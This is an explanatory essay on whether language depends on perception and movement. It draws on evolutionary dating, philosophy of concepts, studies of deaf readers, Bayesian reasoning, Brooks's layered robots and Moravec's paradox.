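# Did perception and movement evolve before language because language requires them?

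## The order in which evolution produced perception, movement and language

Animals perceived their surroundings and moved around for more than half a billion years before any used language. That order is widely accepted, but researchers in biology, psychology and artificial intelligence disagree about the reason for it. Some think perception and movement came first because language needs them. Others think the order results from how evolution works and is weak evidence about language itself. The disagreement matters to engineers, who would like to know whether a machine must learn to see and handle things before it can talk and reason.

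*Sensorimotor competence* is the ability to perceive a changing physical environment and act in it successfully. A trout that holds its place in a current has it, and so does a toddler who crosses a cluttered room without falling. *Language* is open-ended communication, whether spoken, signed or written, in which words combine by rules to express new meanings.

That definition excludes the signals of other animals, even informative ones. Vervet monkeys give different alarm calls for different predators. In 1980 Robert Seyfarth, Dorothy Cheney and Peter Marler reported that they had played recordings of these calls to wild vervets in Kenya when no predator was near. The leopard call made monkeys on the ground run into the trees, the eagle call made them look up, and the snake call made them look down at the ground around them. So a vervet can learn from a call what kind of danger to expect.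 But vervets have few calls and do not join them into a message such as "yesterday's leopard has gone". Some ingredients of language do occur elsewhere. *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language* (2026) lists vocal learning in songbirds, parrots and whales, and limited forms of combination in tool use and action planning. According to the paper, people are distinctive in how tightly these abilities are coupled, which lets a speaker refer to absent or hypothetical events and keep track of them through a long conversation.

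Perception, movement and the human capacity for language all evolved, largely through natural selection. Individuals differ, partly through inheritance, and those with inherited traits that help them survive and breed leave more offspring, so the helpful variants become more common over the generations. For example, the ability to digest milk in adulthood evolved alongside herding in several human populations independently (Key, 2026, *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*). A variant spreads because of its effects on its current carriers, regardless of what might later evolve from it. New organs and abilities therefore arise by modification of old ones, and the creatures at every stage must be able to survive and breed.

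### The dated sequence

| What appeared | When | What the date rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Last common ancestor of all living cells | about 4.2 billion years ago | inference from genes |
| Animals | about 595 million years ago | inference from genes; fossils from 574 million |
| Nervous systems | roughly 600 to 570 million years ago | inference from living animals |
| Animals with compound eyes and jointed legs | about 523 million years ago | fossils |
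| Mammals, in the broad sense | about 230 million years ago | fossils |
| Last common ancestor of living primates | about 67 million years ago | inference from genes |
| Split between human and chimpanzee lines | 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago | inference from genes |
| Oldest known stone tools | 3.3 million years ago | artefacts |
| Language | disputed: 1.8 million to 50,000 years ago | inference only |
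| Writing | a little over 5,000 years ago | artefacts |

Most of the inferred dates come from a method called the molecular clock. Copying errors accumulate in DNA, so once two lineages stop interbreeding, their DNA grows more different over time. Biologists count the differences between living species, use fossils of known age to estimate how fast such differences build up, and calculate when the lineages split.

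Researchers date the earliest life mainly from genes, because palaeontologists still argue over the oldest claimed fossils. *The nature of the last universal common ancestor* (Moody, Álvarez-Carretero and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the most recent ancestor shared by all living things lived 4.09 to 4.33 billion years ago. The team used genes that had already duplicated before that ancestor lived. Each later split between species appears in both copies, so the team could use each fossil date twice. The first cells must be older, by an unknown amount, because in the team's reconstruction the ancestor already had about 2,600 proteins, as many as a modern bacterium, and lived among other microbes.

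Animals came more than three and a half billion years later. Earlier clock studies had dated their origin to before 635 million years ago, long before any undisputed animal fossil. In *Ediacaran origin and Ediacaran-Cambrian diversification of Metazoa*, Carlisle, Yin and colleagues (2024) recalibrated the clock after geologists had redated two key fossil deposits. Their main analysis dated the origin of animals to between 599 and 590 million years ago. The oldest fossil they accept as definitely an animal is *Charnia*, from 574 million years ago, which had no muscles or nerves and did not move about.

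The first nerve cells left no direct trace, so biologists date them by comparing living animals. Sponges have no neurons, but jellyfish and their relatives do, as do bilaterians, the group of two-sided animals that includes insects and people. *Early transitions in the evolution of cognition* (2025) says the neurons of these two groups almost certainly have a common origin (comb jellies, which also have neurons, are a harder case). If so, neurons are older than the split between jellyfish and bilaterians, and the dates of Carlisle and colleagues place them between about 600 and 570 million years ago. *On being a Hydra with, and without, a nervous system* instead gives about 560 million years, while *In vivo replication of a fully functional nerve net* (2026) puts the jellyfish split at more than 650 million years ago, which would make it older than the recalibrated date for the origin of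 animals.

*Early transitions* links the origin of neurons closely to cells specialised for sensing and moving. It cites a proposal by the biologist Detlev Arendt and his collaborators that the first nerve nets coordinated contractions and the beating of cilia, the tiny hairs that some small animals use to swim or to sweep in food. On this account, nervous systems first evolved to control movement. Burrows from 565 million years ago may be the earliest evidence of an animal moving from place to place, though palaeontologists disagree about what made them.

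The evidence is much more solid from the Cambrian period, which began about 539 million years ago. Trilobites, extinct relatives of insects and crabs, had elaborate compound eyes from their first appearance about 523 million years ago, according to *A 390 million-year-old hyper-compound eye in Devonian phacopid trilobites* (Schoenemann, Clarkson and colleagues, 2021). *Brain anatomy of the Cambrian fossil Jianfengia multisegmentalis informs euarthropod phylogeny* (Strausfeld, Andrew and colleagues, 2025) describes the visual system and brain of another early Cambrian arthropod. Arthropods therefore had eyes, legs and a brain to connect them more than half a billion years ago.

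*The decline and fall of the mammalian stem* (2024) dates the split between the mammal and reptile lines to 315 to 330 million years ago. Mammals in the broad sense appeared in the Late Triassic, according to *The origin and early evolution of metatherian mammals*, but the common ancestor of living mammals is hard to date because the early fossils are scarce and fragmentary. *Modeling the effects of climate risk on primates globally* (2026) dates primates to 66.9 million years ago, close to the extinction of the dinosaurs, by comparing mitochondrial genes from 424 species. The range for the split from chimpanzees comes from *Complete sequencing of ape genomes* (2025).

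Stone tools survive in sediment that can be dated, but the oldest ones found are unlikely to be the oldest made. The oldest known tools come from Lomekwi 3, a site in Kenya. Key fitted a statistical model to the known early sites and estimated that deliberate stone-flaking began about 3.9 million years ago, some 600,000 years before the Lomekwi tools.

### When language began

Speech leaves no fossils, and writing is far too young to help. Every date for language is therefore an argument from something else.

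One argument about when language arose starts from the fact that all living human populations have it. The capacity for language should therefore be older than the first lasting division among those populations, which separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, collected 15 genetic studies of that division and took the median of their dates, about 135,000 years ago, give or take 20,000. The individual estimates ranged from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago. The median is an estimate of the latest date by which the capacity existed, and people may have had it, or used it, long before. However, a capacity that arose after the division could still have spread if the separated groups went on interbreeding.

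Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals already had recognisably modern language about half a million years ago. Part of their evidence is that Neanderthals and living people share two human-specific changes in the protein made by *FOXP2*, a gene in which mutations cause speech disorders. Berwick, Hauser and Tattersall (2013), in *Neanderthal language?*, replied that *FOXP2* is involved in producing speech but has little to do with the central control of language, and that Neanderthals lacked the human variants of several other genes that researchers have linked to language. The two sides also disagree about pace, with Dediu and Levinson describing a slow accumulation of small changes and *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (2014) defending a recent and rapid emergence.

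Newer genetic work partly supports the older date. In *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans*, Casten, Koomar and colleagues (2026) studied stretches of DNA that changed unusually fast after the split from chimpanzees but before the split from Neanderthals. These stretches make up less than a thousandth of the genome. Among 350 children, variants in them accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in how well a child could repeat sentences, slightly more than the variants the team scored in the rest of the genome. The variants in these stretches had no detectable connection with non-verbal intelligence, and the team found related effects on verbal abilities in much larger samples. Part of the genetic basis of spoken language therefore seems to predate the Neanderthal split. This doesn't show that anyone was talking at that time, because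 DNA can change long before its carriers use the result for speech.

The oldest date for language considered here comes from archaeology. Key raises the possibility that *Homo erectus* needed some language to pass on how to make hand-axes, a practice that began around 1.8 million years ago. But Key also notes that clear dependence on accumulated culture appears only about 600,000 years ago, and points to a later origin for complex language. Dediu and Levinson report that, when they wrote, researchers in their field usually assumed language began 50,000 to 100,000 years ago.

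None of this changes the order. Even if *Homo erectus* did talk, trilobites were finding their way by sight almost 300 times as long ago. If language began when Miyagawa and colleagues estimate, trilobites were doing so about 4,000 times as long ago.

### Turing's machine without a body

Computing researchers took up the question of what language needs almost as soon as there were computers. In 1948 the British mathematician Alan Turing wrote "Intelligent Machinery", a report that went unpublished for some two decades. As the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes in *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing considered two approaches. One was to replace a man part by part with television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled remotely by an immense computer. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine,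 but too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what could be done with a brain that had more or less no body.

He then listed five things for such a brain to try: games such as chess, learning languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He preferred tasks that needed little contact with the outside world. He wrote that learning languages would be the most impressive of the five because it was the most human, but that it seemed to "depend rather too much on sense organs and locomotion to be feasible".

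Turing did not elaborate on the remark, which seems slightly inconsistent with his readiness to let the same machine translate. Early researchers in artificial intelligence nonetheless worked much as he had suggested. Brooks observes that games, translation and mathematics made up a large part of the field's first decade, a list that does not include language learning.

Language models are now the machines that bear most directly on Turing's doubt. A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, trained to predict text. A program feeds the network a passage, compares its prediction of the next word or word-fragment with the one that follows, and adjusts the values to make the right answer more probable. Engineers repeat this over enormous quantities of human writing. They usually then train the network on tasks such as answering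 questions or writing programs, and often on pictures and sound as well. To produce text, the network predicts one fragment, adds it to the passage, and predicts again. The trained network can converse fluently on almost any subject, although it has no legs or hands.

### Two explanations of the order

Turing's remark implies an explanation of the order in which these abilities evolved, though he was not writing about evolution. If learning a language depends on sense organs and locomotion, then some animals had to have both before any could speak. People who hold this view argue that words get their meaning from our interactions with the things they name, and that reasoning reuses parts of the brain that first guided the body. If they are right, a machine would need its own perception and movement before it could have language, or at least more than an imitation of it.

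The rival explanation attributes the order to conditions specific to evolution. Each heritable change must help the animal that carries it, or at least do it little harm, and that animal has to feed itself and avoid predators. A creature that could talk but not find food would have left no descendants. Brains also use a lot of energy, so a large one is a burden until the animal can gather enough food to run it. Engineers face neither restriction, because they can supply a machine with electricity and keep it even if it cannot move around.

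The claim that language requires perception and movement could mean that nothing can have language without them, or only that evolution could not have produced language without them. If language and reasoning do depend on perception and movement, robots that can cope with the physical world have to come first, and a system trained on text will reach a limit that more text cannot remove. If only evolution needed that order, machines could become expert in law or mathematics long before they can clear a table, and a lack of capable robots would not mean that capable reasoning is far off.

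## What it means for language to depend on perception and movement

The claim that language requires perception and movement may also mean that children need them to learn to talk. Each version of the claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while another is false.

### Four kinds of dependency

| Kind | Claim | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | No system of any kind can have language without having sensorimotor competence itself | One system that has language and lacks sensorimotor competence |
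| Developmental | A human being cannot acquire language without first acquiring certain perceptual or motor skills | A person who acquired language without those skills |
| Evolutionary | Natural selection cannot produce language in a lineage that lacks sensorimotor competence | A lineage that evolved language while lacking it |
| Inherited | A system can have language without sensorimotor competence, but only by learning from others who have that competence | Proof of constitutive dependency, or a system without the competence that developed language with no such teachers |

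Constitutive dependency is the broadest of these claims, because it covers animals, machines and anything else that might talk. Philosophers have long debated a related claim, that thinking requires senses. In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) distinguishes the claim that humans cannot think without ever having had senses from the claim that nothing can think without ever having had them. Aristotle and Aquinas accepted the first but rejected the second, because they held that angels think without sensing. Chalmers also rejects the second. He imagines a being with no senses that works through proofs in arithmetic, and finds nothing in current philosophy or cognitive science that rules it out. He offers this as a challenge to his opponents but admits it is not decisive.

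A theory about concepts gives one reason to believe in constitutive dependency. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a concept has *sensorimotor grounding* if its representation in the mind reduces to, or is intrinsically connected with, representations of sensing and moving. The concept "football" might consist partly of representations of kicking, the look of a pitch and the sound of a struck ball. If all concepts were like this, a speaker would need such representations. But a person might keep them after losing the ability to see and move. An adult who had lost both abilities but could still follow a conversation would refute the claim that speakers must have sensorimotor competence now, but not the weaker claim that they must have had it once.

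A defender of constitutive dependency can also deny that an apparent counterexample has language. Chalmers discusses the same move in the debate about thought, where someone might say that a machine without senses only "schminks", meaning that it does everything we associate with thinking but lacks a hidden ingredient. He replies that schminking would be in many ways tantamount to thinking. A fair test needs a definition of language that both sides accept beforehand and that doesn't mention the senses. It also needs a definition of sensing. Chalmers points out that if any input counts as a sense, a language model's text input does too. But receiving text doesn't amount to sensorimotor competence, because it isn't the same as perceiving a changing physical environment.

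If constitutive dependency is true, so is evolutionary dependency, because natural selection cannot produce something impossible. Children would also need sensorimotor competence by the time they could talk, though they might acquire both at once. Inherited dependency would be false, because it allows for speakers who lack that competence.

Developmental dependency entails none of the others. If infants could not learn words until they could follow an adult's gaze, that would be a fact about human infants, and a machine or another species might learn words another way. Evolutionary dependency could be true simply because animals that cannot find food leave no descendants, in which case we could infer nothing from it about children or machines. It is also very hard to refute by observation, since the only lineage known to have language could see and move long before it had language.

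According to inherited dependency, a language user must either have sensorimotor competence or borrow its words from others who have it. Chalmers argues that a system that receives only text could use the name "Obama" to refer to the man, because the people who use the name connect it to him through a chain of causes. The first speakers had nobody to borrow from, so if inherited dependency is true, they must have had sensorimotor competence themselves. Evolutionary dependency would then be true as well, except for a species that learned to talk from another species.

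### Reading without hearing

The fact that one ability appeared before another doesn't by itself show that the later one requires it. People talked for at least tens of thousands of years before anyone wrote. Alphabets represent the sounds of speech, and hearing children usually learn to read by connecting letters with those sounds. But some people who have been deaf since before they could learn to talk read very well, so reading doesn't require having heard speech.

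Costello, Caffarra and colleagues (2021), in *Reading without phonology*, compared 20 deaf readers of Spanish with 20 hearing readers. Spanish spelling follows pronunciation closely, so it should encourage people to read by sound. The participants decided whether strings of letters were real words. Some of the false words sounded like real words when read aloud, as "brane" does in English. Hearing readers made errors on 17 per cent of these, compared with about 5 per cent of the other false words. For the deaf readers the figures were about 5 and 4 per cent, a difference that was not statistically significant. Recordings of brain activity also showed an effect of sound in the hearing readers but none in the deaf readers.

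The experiment shows how some skilled deaf readers read, but not how they learned. An earlier study of less skilled deaf readers of Spanish did find signs that they used sound. Many deaf people also find reading hard, and *Neural networks mediating sentence reading in the deaf* puts their average level at that of an American fourth-grader, aged nine or ten.

Lack of sound may be only part of the reason. Mayberry and colleagues combined 57 studies of deaf readers and found that skill with speech sounds accounted for 11 per cent of the variation in reading ability, while general ability in a language, signed or spoken, accounted for up to 35 per cent. *Reading with deaf eyes* cautions that the low figure for sound skills doesn't set deaf readers apart, because other researchers put it at only 12 per cent among hearing readers. Other papers also support the importance of general language ability.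 *Sign Language Ability in Young Deaf Signers Predicts Comprehension of Written Sentences* links children's skill in signing to their understanding of written English, and *Does early exposure to spoken and sign language affect reading fluency* describes early language development as the most important influence identified by recent research.

Hearing speech therefore seems to make reading easier to learn without being necessary for it. *Deaf Child Signers' Reading Behaviors* explains that deaf children who grow up signing learn to read English as a second language. People who could hear developed the written language these children learn, so their reading depends on hearing in roughly the sense of inherited dependency, even though they don't need to hear in order to read.

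### The stone arch

Some things are needed to make an object but not once it exists. In *Seven Clues to the Origin of Life*, the chemist Cairns-Smith (1985) gave the example of a stone arch. The stones in a finished arch hold each other up, so it can't be built one stone at a time without support. The builder can first pile up a solid wall, stone by stone, and then remove the stones underneath. In cells, proteins are needed to make catalysts and catalysts are needed to make proteins, so Cairns-Smith inferred that earlier parts, now missing, had once supported the system.

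Perception and movement could have supported language as scaffolding supports an arch during construction. If so, evolution could not have produced language without them, but language might work without them once it existed. The need for scaffolding also depends on the builder. A mason might use a wooden frame instead of a wall, and an engineer could cast the whole arch in concrete.

A scaffold may also help without being necessary. Neto, Meynell and Jones (2023) examine how psychologists and evolutionary biologists use the term in *Scaffolds and Scaffolding*, and conclude that a scaffold makes an otherwise unlikely outcome more probable. One of their examples is an adult who helps a child cross the road until the child can do it alone. The child might have learned without help, but at greater risk.

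A part that was once optional can also become indispensable. *Intelligent Design versus Evolution* describes the biologist Allen Orr's argument for this. Suppose that part A works alone and that adding part B makes it work better. If A then changes into a form that works better still, but only with B, removing B would stop the system. *The Evolution of Biological Complexity* (2006) gives a possible starting point for such a change in RNase P, a molecule made of RNA and protein that helps cells process other RNA. Its RNA can work alone, but is far less active without the protein. If a mutation destroyed the RNA's ability to work alone and the protein made up for the loss, the protein would become essential. So even if the human brain now needs its circuits for movement to handle language, language may not have required them at the start.

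Nobody can observe whether human language would keep working without perception and movement, because people need to see and move for many other reasons and evolution never removed those abilities. Some researchers doubt that perception and movement are only temporary supports that language needed while it evolved. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, argue that animal brains have no separate thinking part to which the senses and muscles are merely attached. They point out that visual connections spread throughout the primate cortex, including areas involved in working memory and numbers. They also cite experiments on infants who failed a standard test of understanding that a hidden object still exists. Some of these infants passed when researchers put weights on their arms or stood them up.

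This is good evidence that bodies shape how animals think, and it makes developmental and evolutionary dependency more plausible. But all of it comes from brains that evolved to control bodies. To establish constitutive dependency, one would also have to show that no other kind of system could perform the same functions differently.

### Two meanings of "accident"

Those who reject constitutive dependency sometimes call the evolutionary order an accident, which can mean two things. One is a chance event that could have gone differently. Cairns-Smith's example is the "handedness" of amino acids. Most amino acids can exist in two mirror-image forms, left-handed and right-handed. Living things build their proteins from the left-handed form, although as far as Cairns-Smith could see, the right-handed form would have worked just as well. He compares the outcome to a coin toss. All living things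 have the same form because they share an ancestor in which it was already fixed.

An accident can also follow predictably from a constraint that has nothing to do with the ability in question. Cairns-Smith notes that a human designer can list, collect and then assemble the components of a machine, whereas evolution "has no plan" and cannot stock parts for later. Similarly, a business that has to pay rent every month will develop products that sell quickly before products that take ten years. The order in which it develops them will reflect the rent as well as the difficulty of making each one. A company with a rich patron could work in a different order.

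Evolution might produce perception and movement before language on every planet where language arises, even if language doesn't require them. So even a universal order wouldn't show that language depends on them.

### How much the order proves

Bayes' rule is a theorem of probability used to calculate how much a piece of evidence should change a belief. We compare how probable the evidence would be if the belief were true with how probable it would be if the belief were false.

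Let *D* be constitutive dependency. Let *S* be the rival hypothesis, that language has no such requirement and that perception and movement came first because of the way natural selection works. Let *O* be the observed order. If *D* and *S* are the only possibilities, then

P(D | O) = P(O | D) × P(D) ÷ [P(O | D) × P(D) + P(O | S) × P(S)]

where P(D | O) means the probability of *D* once we know *O*. Suppose that someone starts out undecided, with a probability of 0.5 for each hypothesis. Constitutive dependency predicts the order with probability 1. The rival predicts it with a probability of, say, 0.95, which leaves a small chance that evolution could have found some strange route to a talking creature that could not see or move. The result is 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.475), or about 0.51. Learning the order has raised belief in dependency from 50 to 51 per cent.

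The figure of 0.95 is an illustration, and the answer depends heavily on it:

| Probability of the order if language has no such requirement | Belief in dependency, starting from 50% |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 56% |
| 0.5 (a coin toss) | 67% |
| 0.1 | 91% |

The order is therefore strong evidence for constitutive dependency only to someone who thinks natural selection could easily have produced talkers that couldn't perceive their surroundings or move around in them. That is hard to believe of any creature that has to stay alive. The calculation leaves constitutive dependency about as probable as it was before, so the case for it has to rest on other grounds.

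### One case of language

As far as anyone knows, language has evolved only once. The world's thousands of languages all rest on one biological capacity, so they do not count as separate cases. *What is human language, when did it evolve* notes that all humans can learn one another's languages, and treats this as evidence that they share the underlying anatomy and brain mechanisms.

Biologists know from other traits how misleading a single case can be. Thousands of mammal species have both fur and small bones in the middle ear, but they inherited both from shared ancestors, so together they provide only one case as evidence that one trait depends on the other. Boyko and Beaulieu (2022), in *Reducing the Biases in False Correlations Between Discrete Characters*, generated 100 artificial data sets in which one group had both traits and every other species had neither. A widely used method for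 comparing models gave, on average, about 93 per cent of the weight to the model in which the traits influenced each other. Uyeda, Zenil-Ferguson and Pennell (2018), in *Rethinking phylogenetic comparative methods*, found a similar problem with traits that vary by degree, such as size. They simulated pairs of unrelated traits that both changed suddenly on the same branch of a family tree, and standard methods reported a link more often as the change got larger.

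Boyko and Beaulieu attribute part of the problem to trait combinations that nobody has observed. If no species has one trait without the other, researchers cannot tell from the data how quickly either would appear or disappear alone. When Boyko and Beaulieu removed the unobserved combinations from their models, the model with dependence and the model without it became the same. For language, the missing combination is a lineage that talks but cannot perceive or move. Plants' lack of language doesn't supply the missing evidence, because almost all the animals that can see and move never evolved language either.

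*How to approach the study of syndromes in macroevolution and ecology* says that researchers have much more power to find causes when a combination of traits has several separate origins. But even ten separate origins of language would be weak evidence for constitutive dependency, because the rival hypothesis predicts nearly the same thing each time. If all ten had occurred in animals that could already see and move, and the rival hypothesis gave each a probability of 0.95, belief in constitutive dependency would rise from 50 per cent to only about 63.

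The parts of language are easier to compare across species than the whole. *Evolutionary Developmental Biology and Human Language Evolution* reports growing agreement that some components, such as vocal learning, have counterparts in other species. Comparing them can show what helps a component evolve, and cases where it evolved more than once can help show whether the order in which traits appeared was constrained or due to chance. But all these animals perceive and move, so the comparisons cannot show whether language as a whole would work without a body.

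Better evidence would come from cases where one ability is present without the other. Researchers can test developmental dependency one skill at a time by studying people who have had little sight, hearing or movement from birth, since anyone who acquires language without a skill shows that the skill was unnecessary. They can test constitutive dependency with machines. A machine that had language but could not perceive or act in a physical environment would refute it, while evidence for it would come from machines trained on text that kept failing at language in ways that only adding cameras and hands could fix.

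A machine that learned from human writing would not refute inherited dependency, because the writers had bodies. To refute inherited dependency as well, a group of machines would have to develop an open-ended language of their own, with no human text to learn from and no physical surroundings to perceive.

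## The argument that what evolution took longest over must come first

The order in which abilities evolved is weak evidence that later ones cannot exist without earlier ones. The roboticists Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec also considered how long each step took. Evolution needed billions of years to produce animals that could see and move well, and then apparently very little time to produce ones that could speak and reason. Both concluded that anyone who wants to build an intelligent machine should start with perception and movement.

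### The steps of the argument

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) gives a chronology of life that runs from single cells (3.5 billion years ago) through fish (550 million), mammals (250 million) and humans in roughly their present form (2.5 million) to writing, less than 5,000 years ago. Expert knowledge came only in the last few hundred years. Some of his dates have since been revised. He put the first primates at 120 million years ago, nearly twice the current estimate. But the later steps still come much closer together than the earlier ones.

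He inferred that language, reason and expert knowledge are "all rather simple once the essence of being and reacting are available". By this essence he meant the ability to move around in a changing environment and sense it well enough to survive and reproduce, which is sensorimotor competence in all but name. The full argument runs as follows:

1. Evolution took a very long time to produce animals that could sense and move well, and a short time after that to produce language and reasoning.
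2. The time that evolution took over an ability shows how hard the ability is to produce.
3. So sensing and moving are hard, while language and reasoning are fairly simple for a creature that can already do both.
4. Nothing can be intelligent unless sensors and motors connect its internal representations to the physical world.
5. So engineers should begin with simple creatures that can cope with the physical world, and add abilities to them one at a time.

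Steps 1 to 3 lead to the ease claim, that language is easy to add to a competent animal. Step 4 is the necessity claim, that nothing could have language or reason without that competence. Either could be true without the other. Knowing Spanish makes Portuguese easy to learn, but many people learn Portuguese without it. Being able to read is necessary for studying law but doesn't make the subject easy.

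The time an ability took to evolve is evidence only of how difficult it is, and only if step 2 is right. Step 2 is doubtful because a long wait can have causes other than difficulty. We can't tell from how long fish took to evolve whether something with no fish among its ancestors could reason. Brooks therefore needed separate support for step 4, which he called the *physical grounding hypothesis*. He applied it strictly, dismissing typed input and output as not physically grounded. The hypothesis extends constitutive dependency from language to intelligence in general.

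Brooks considered that progress may have sped up because evolution had hit on symbols, in which case symbols were the crucial invention and engineers could start with them. He rejected this reading of the dates because mobile robots that relied on symbols performed worse than physically grounded ones. If engineers design symbols without regard to a robot's sensors and motors, he argued, the symbols will not fit them. This is a good reason to design a robot's symbols around its body, but it is no reason to think that every reasoning system needs a body, because this mismatch cannot arise in a system without sensors or motors.

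### Robots built in layers

Brooks spent years trying to carry out step 5. In the conventional robots he criticised, separate modules handled perception and reasoning, and the robot did nothing useful until many of them worked together. He instead built one simple behaviour that worked from sensor to motor, then added another on top. He called this design the *subsumption architecture* and described the approach in *Intelligence Without Representation*, written in 1987 and published in 1991. Each layer can run the robot by itself. A higher layer can block or replace a message in a lower one, but only for about a twelfth of a second at a time, so the lower layer takes over again if the higher one stops sending.

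The first robot, Allen, had three layers. The lowest kept the robot from hitting things. It treated each sonar echo as a push away from the object that reflected it, with nearer objects pushing harder, and moved the robot in the direction of the combined push. The middle layer chose a random direction every ten seconds or so and added it to the pushes, so that Allen wandered without colliding with anything. The top layer picked distant places and headed for them, using the rotation of the wheels to correct for detours caused by the lower layers.

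Later robots, such as the six-legged, one-kilogram Genghis, did more. At first Genghis could only stand, but further layers let it walk without sensing anything, then cope with rough ground, and eventually follow a person by detecting infrared radiation. Brooks reported that his group added each ability without changing the working network underneath, much as evolution has to build on animals that already function.

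The robot Herbert wandered through offices and took empty drink cans from people's desks. The part of its program that found a can turned the robot until its arm faced the can, but sent no message to the arm. The arm began to move when sensors showed that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed whenever something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. So if a person handed Herbert a can, it would pull back its arm just as if it had found the can itself.

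These robots were real achievements for the computers of the time, and they show that a machine can do a surprising amount with no internal description of its surroundings. But none of them talked or did much that most people would call reasoning, so they tested only the earliest part of the sequence. Brooks acknowledged that there were only "vague hopes" of extending either his approach or the traditional one to harder problems, and he listed getting more than about a dozen behaviours to cooperate as an unsolved problem.

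He also had doubts about copying biology too closely. In *Intelligence without Reason*, also from 1991, he noted that evolution had built animals from earlier working systems, that its solutions might be "terribly suboptimal", and that imitating leftover features could be a distraction. He was writing about the structure of nervous systems, but the same caution seems to apply to the order in which they evolved, since that order was also affected by the need to keep every earlier system working.

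### Machines that reasoned before they could see

Computers did not develop in the order Brooks recommended. By 1965 they could prove theorems in logic and geometry, solve calculus problems and play good checkers. In the early 1970s researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to television cameras and robot arms. Moravec (1991) described the result as a shock in *The Universal Robot*. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as first-year university students, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks, and often failed completely. Two decades later, desk-sized computers at his university played chess at grandmaster level if someone typed in the moves, while a machine that could find and move ordinary chess pieces was still complex and unreliable.

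Hans Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* (1988) that computers could fairly easily match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but that giving them a one-year-old's perception and mobility was difficult or impossible. This pattern is now known as *Moravec's paradox*. He argued that our ancestors' survival had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution made large parts of the brain very efficient at both. Rational thought, he suggested, may be less than 100,000 years old, and the parts of the brain that do it are not well organised. Chess seems harder to us than seeing because we are bad at chess, while every healthy person sees superbly.

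The paradox supports the ease claim, since it suggests that reasoning is simple enough for primitive computers. But it undermines the necessity claim, because the programs of 1965 could neither see nor move, so whatever they were doing when they proved a theorem did not require those abilities.

Someone who thinks language requires perception and movement can reply that people had done part of the reasoning programs' work. Moravec himself observed that these programs used small amounts of clear, correct information that people had prepared. This fits the idea that the programs depended on perception and movement indirectly, through those people. He also thought the programs lacked common sense. A medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it had no model of people, diseases or bicycles. On this view, machines had mastered only a narrow kind of reasoning early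 on.

Moravec's plan for building intelligent robots reflects this division. He expected robots with roughly the brain power of reptiles by 2010, robots that could learn like small mammals by 2020, and robots that could rehearse a task in simulation and might be as smart as monkeys by 2030. In the 2030s, engineers would add reasoning by connecting the robots' simulators to programs that the conventional AI industry had been perfecting separately. So Moravec thought a complete humanlike mind needed perception and movement, but that some parts of it could be developed without them. Brooks ruled out adding reasoning this way because he held that a grounded system must extract all its knowledge from physical sensors.

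The paradox itself may be partly an illusion. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay that was online by May 2026, that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. He sorts tasks by how hard they are for people and for machines:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | judging how bright an image is; tic-tac-toe | playing soccer |
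| **Hard for people** | searching the web | predicting hit songs or stock prices |

Researchers are interested in soccer because it is a good test of progress, and in web search because it is useful. They seldom discuss tasks that are trivial or hopeless for both people and machines. Suppose we sorted tasks into four boxes by whether they are easy or hard for people and easy or hard for machines, and each box held 25 tasks. Across all 100 tasks, difficulty for people would not help predict difficulty for machines. But if researchers discussed only the two boxes containing soccer and web search, all 50 tasks in them would fit the paradox that what is easy for people is hard for machines, and vice versa.

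Tasks that are hard for machines can also become easier. Narayanan points out that people used to cite computer vision as an example of Moravec's paradox, until machines abruptly got better at recognising objects around 2012. He says researchers already had most of the necessary ideas when Moravec published *Mind Children*, but progress had to wait until they began running AI on graphics chips.

His objection is a strong argument against using the paradox to forecast which jobs machines will do next. It also weakens the ease claim, which is true only if reasoning is simple in general, not just in the cases researchers like to discuss. It does not help the necessity claim, because even one unrepresentative counterexample would refute it.

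### Language as a thin veneer

In *Mind Children*, Moravec called deliberate reasoning "the thinnest veneer of human thought", and said it worked only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supported it. Richard Sutton, who won the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, called language "just a small veneer on the surface" in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He said that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence.

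Sutton emphasizes learning more than perception and movement. A squirrel tries things, sees what happens and adjusts throughout its life. In his view, language models imitate people who have a model of the world, without acquiring one themselves. Patel objected that only humans have gone to the moon or made semiconductors, so what distinguishes them from other animals must matter. He also pointed out that AI systems could solve difficult mathematical problems, which almost no animal can do, but lacked the continual learning that all mammals have. Sutton replied that this was Moravec's paradox.

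He also treated mathematics as a special case, because a machine can compute what follows from mathematical assumptions but has to learn about the physical world from experience. This is a large exception, because if a machine can do mathematics without a squirrel's abilities, at least one demanding kind of reasoning does not need them. The image of a veneer also fits the claim that reasoning is easy much better than the claim that it requires older abilities, since a cabinetmaker can glue the same veneer to oak or chipboard.

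In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, a reply to Brooks in the same journal volume as *Intelligence Without Representation*, the cognitive scientist David Kirsh (1991) concluded that the veneer may also be thick. Kirsh took Brooks to mean that about 97 per cent of human activity needs no concepts. Having a concept, in Kirsh's sense, means being able to recognise what different situations have in common and combine that idea with others. Someone with the concept "red" can think of red apples and red paint, including ones that don't exist.

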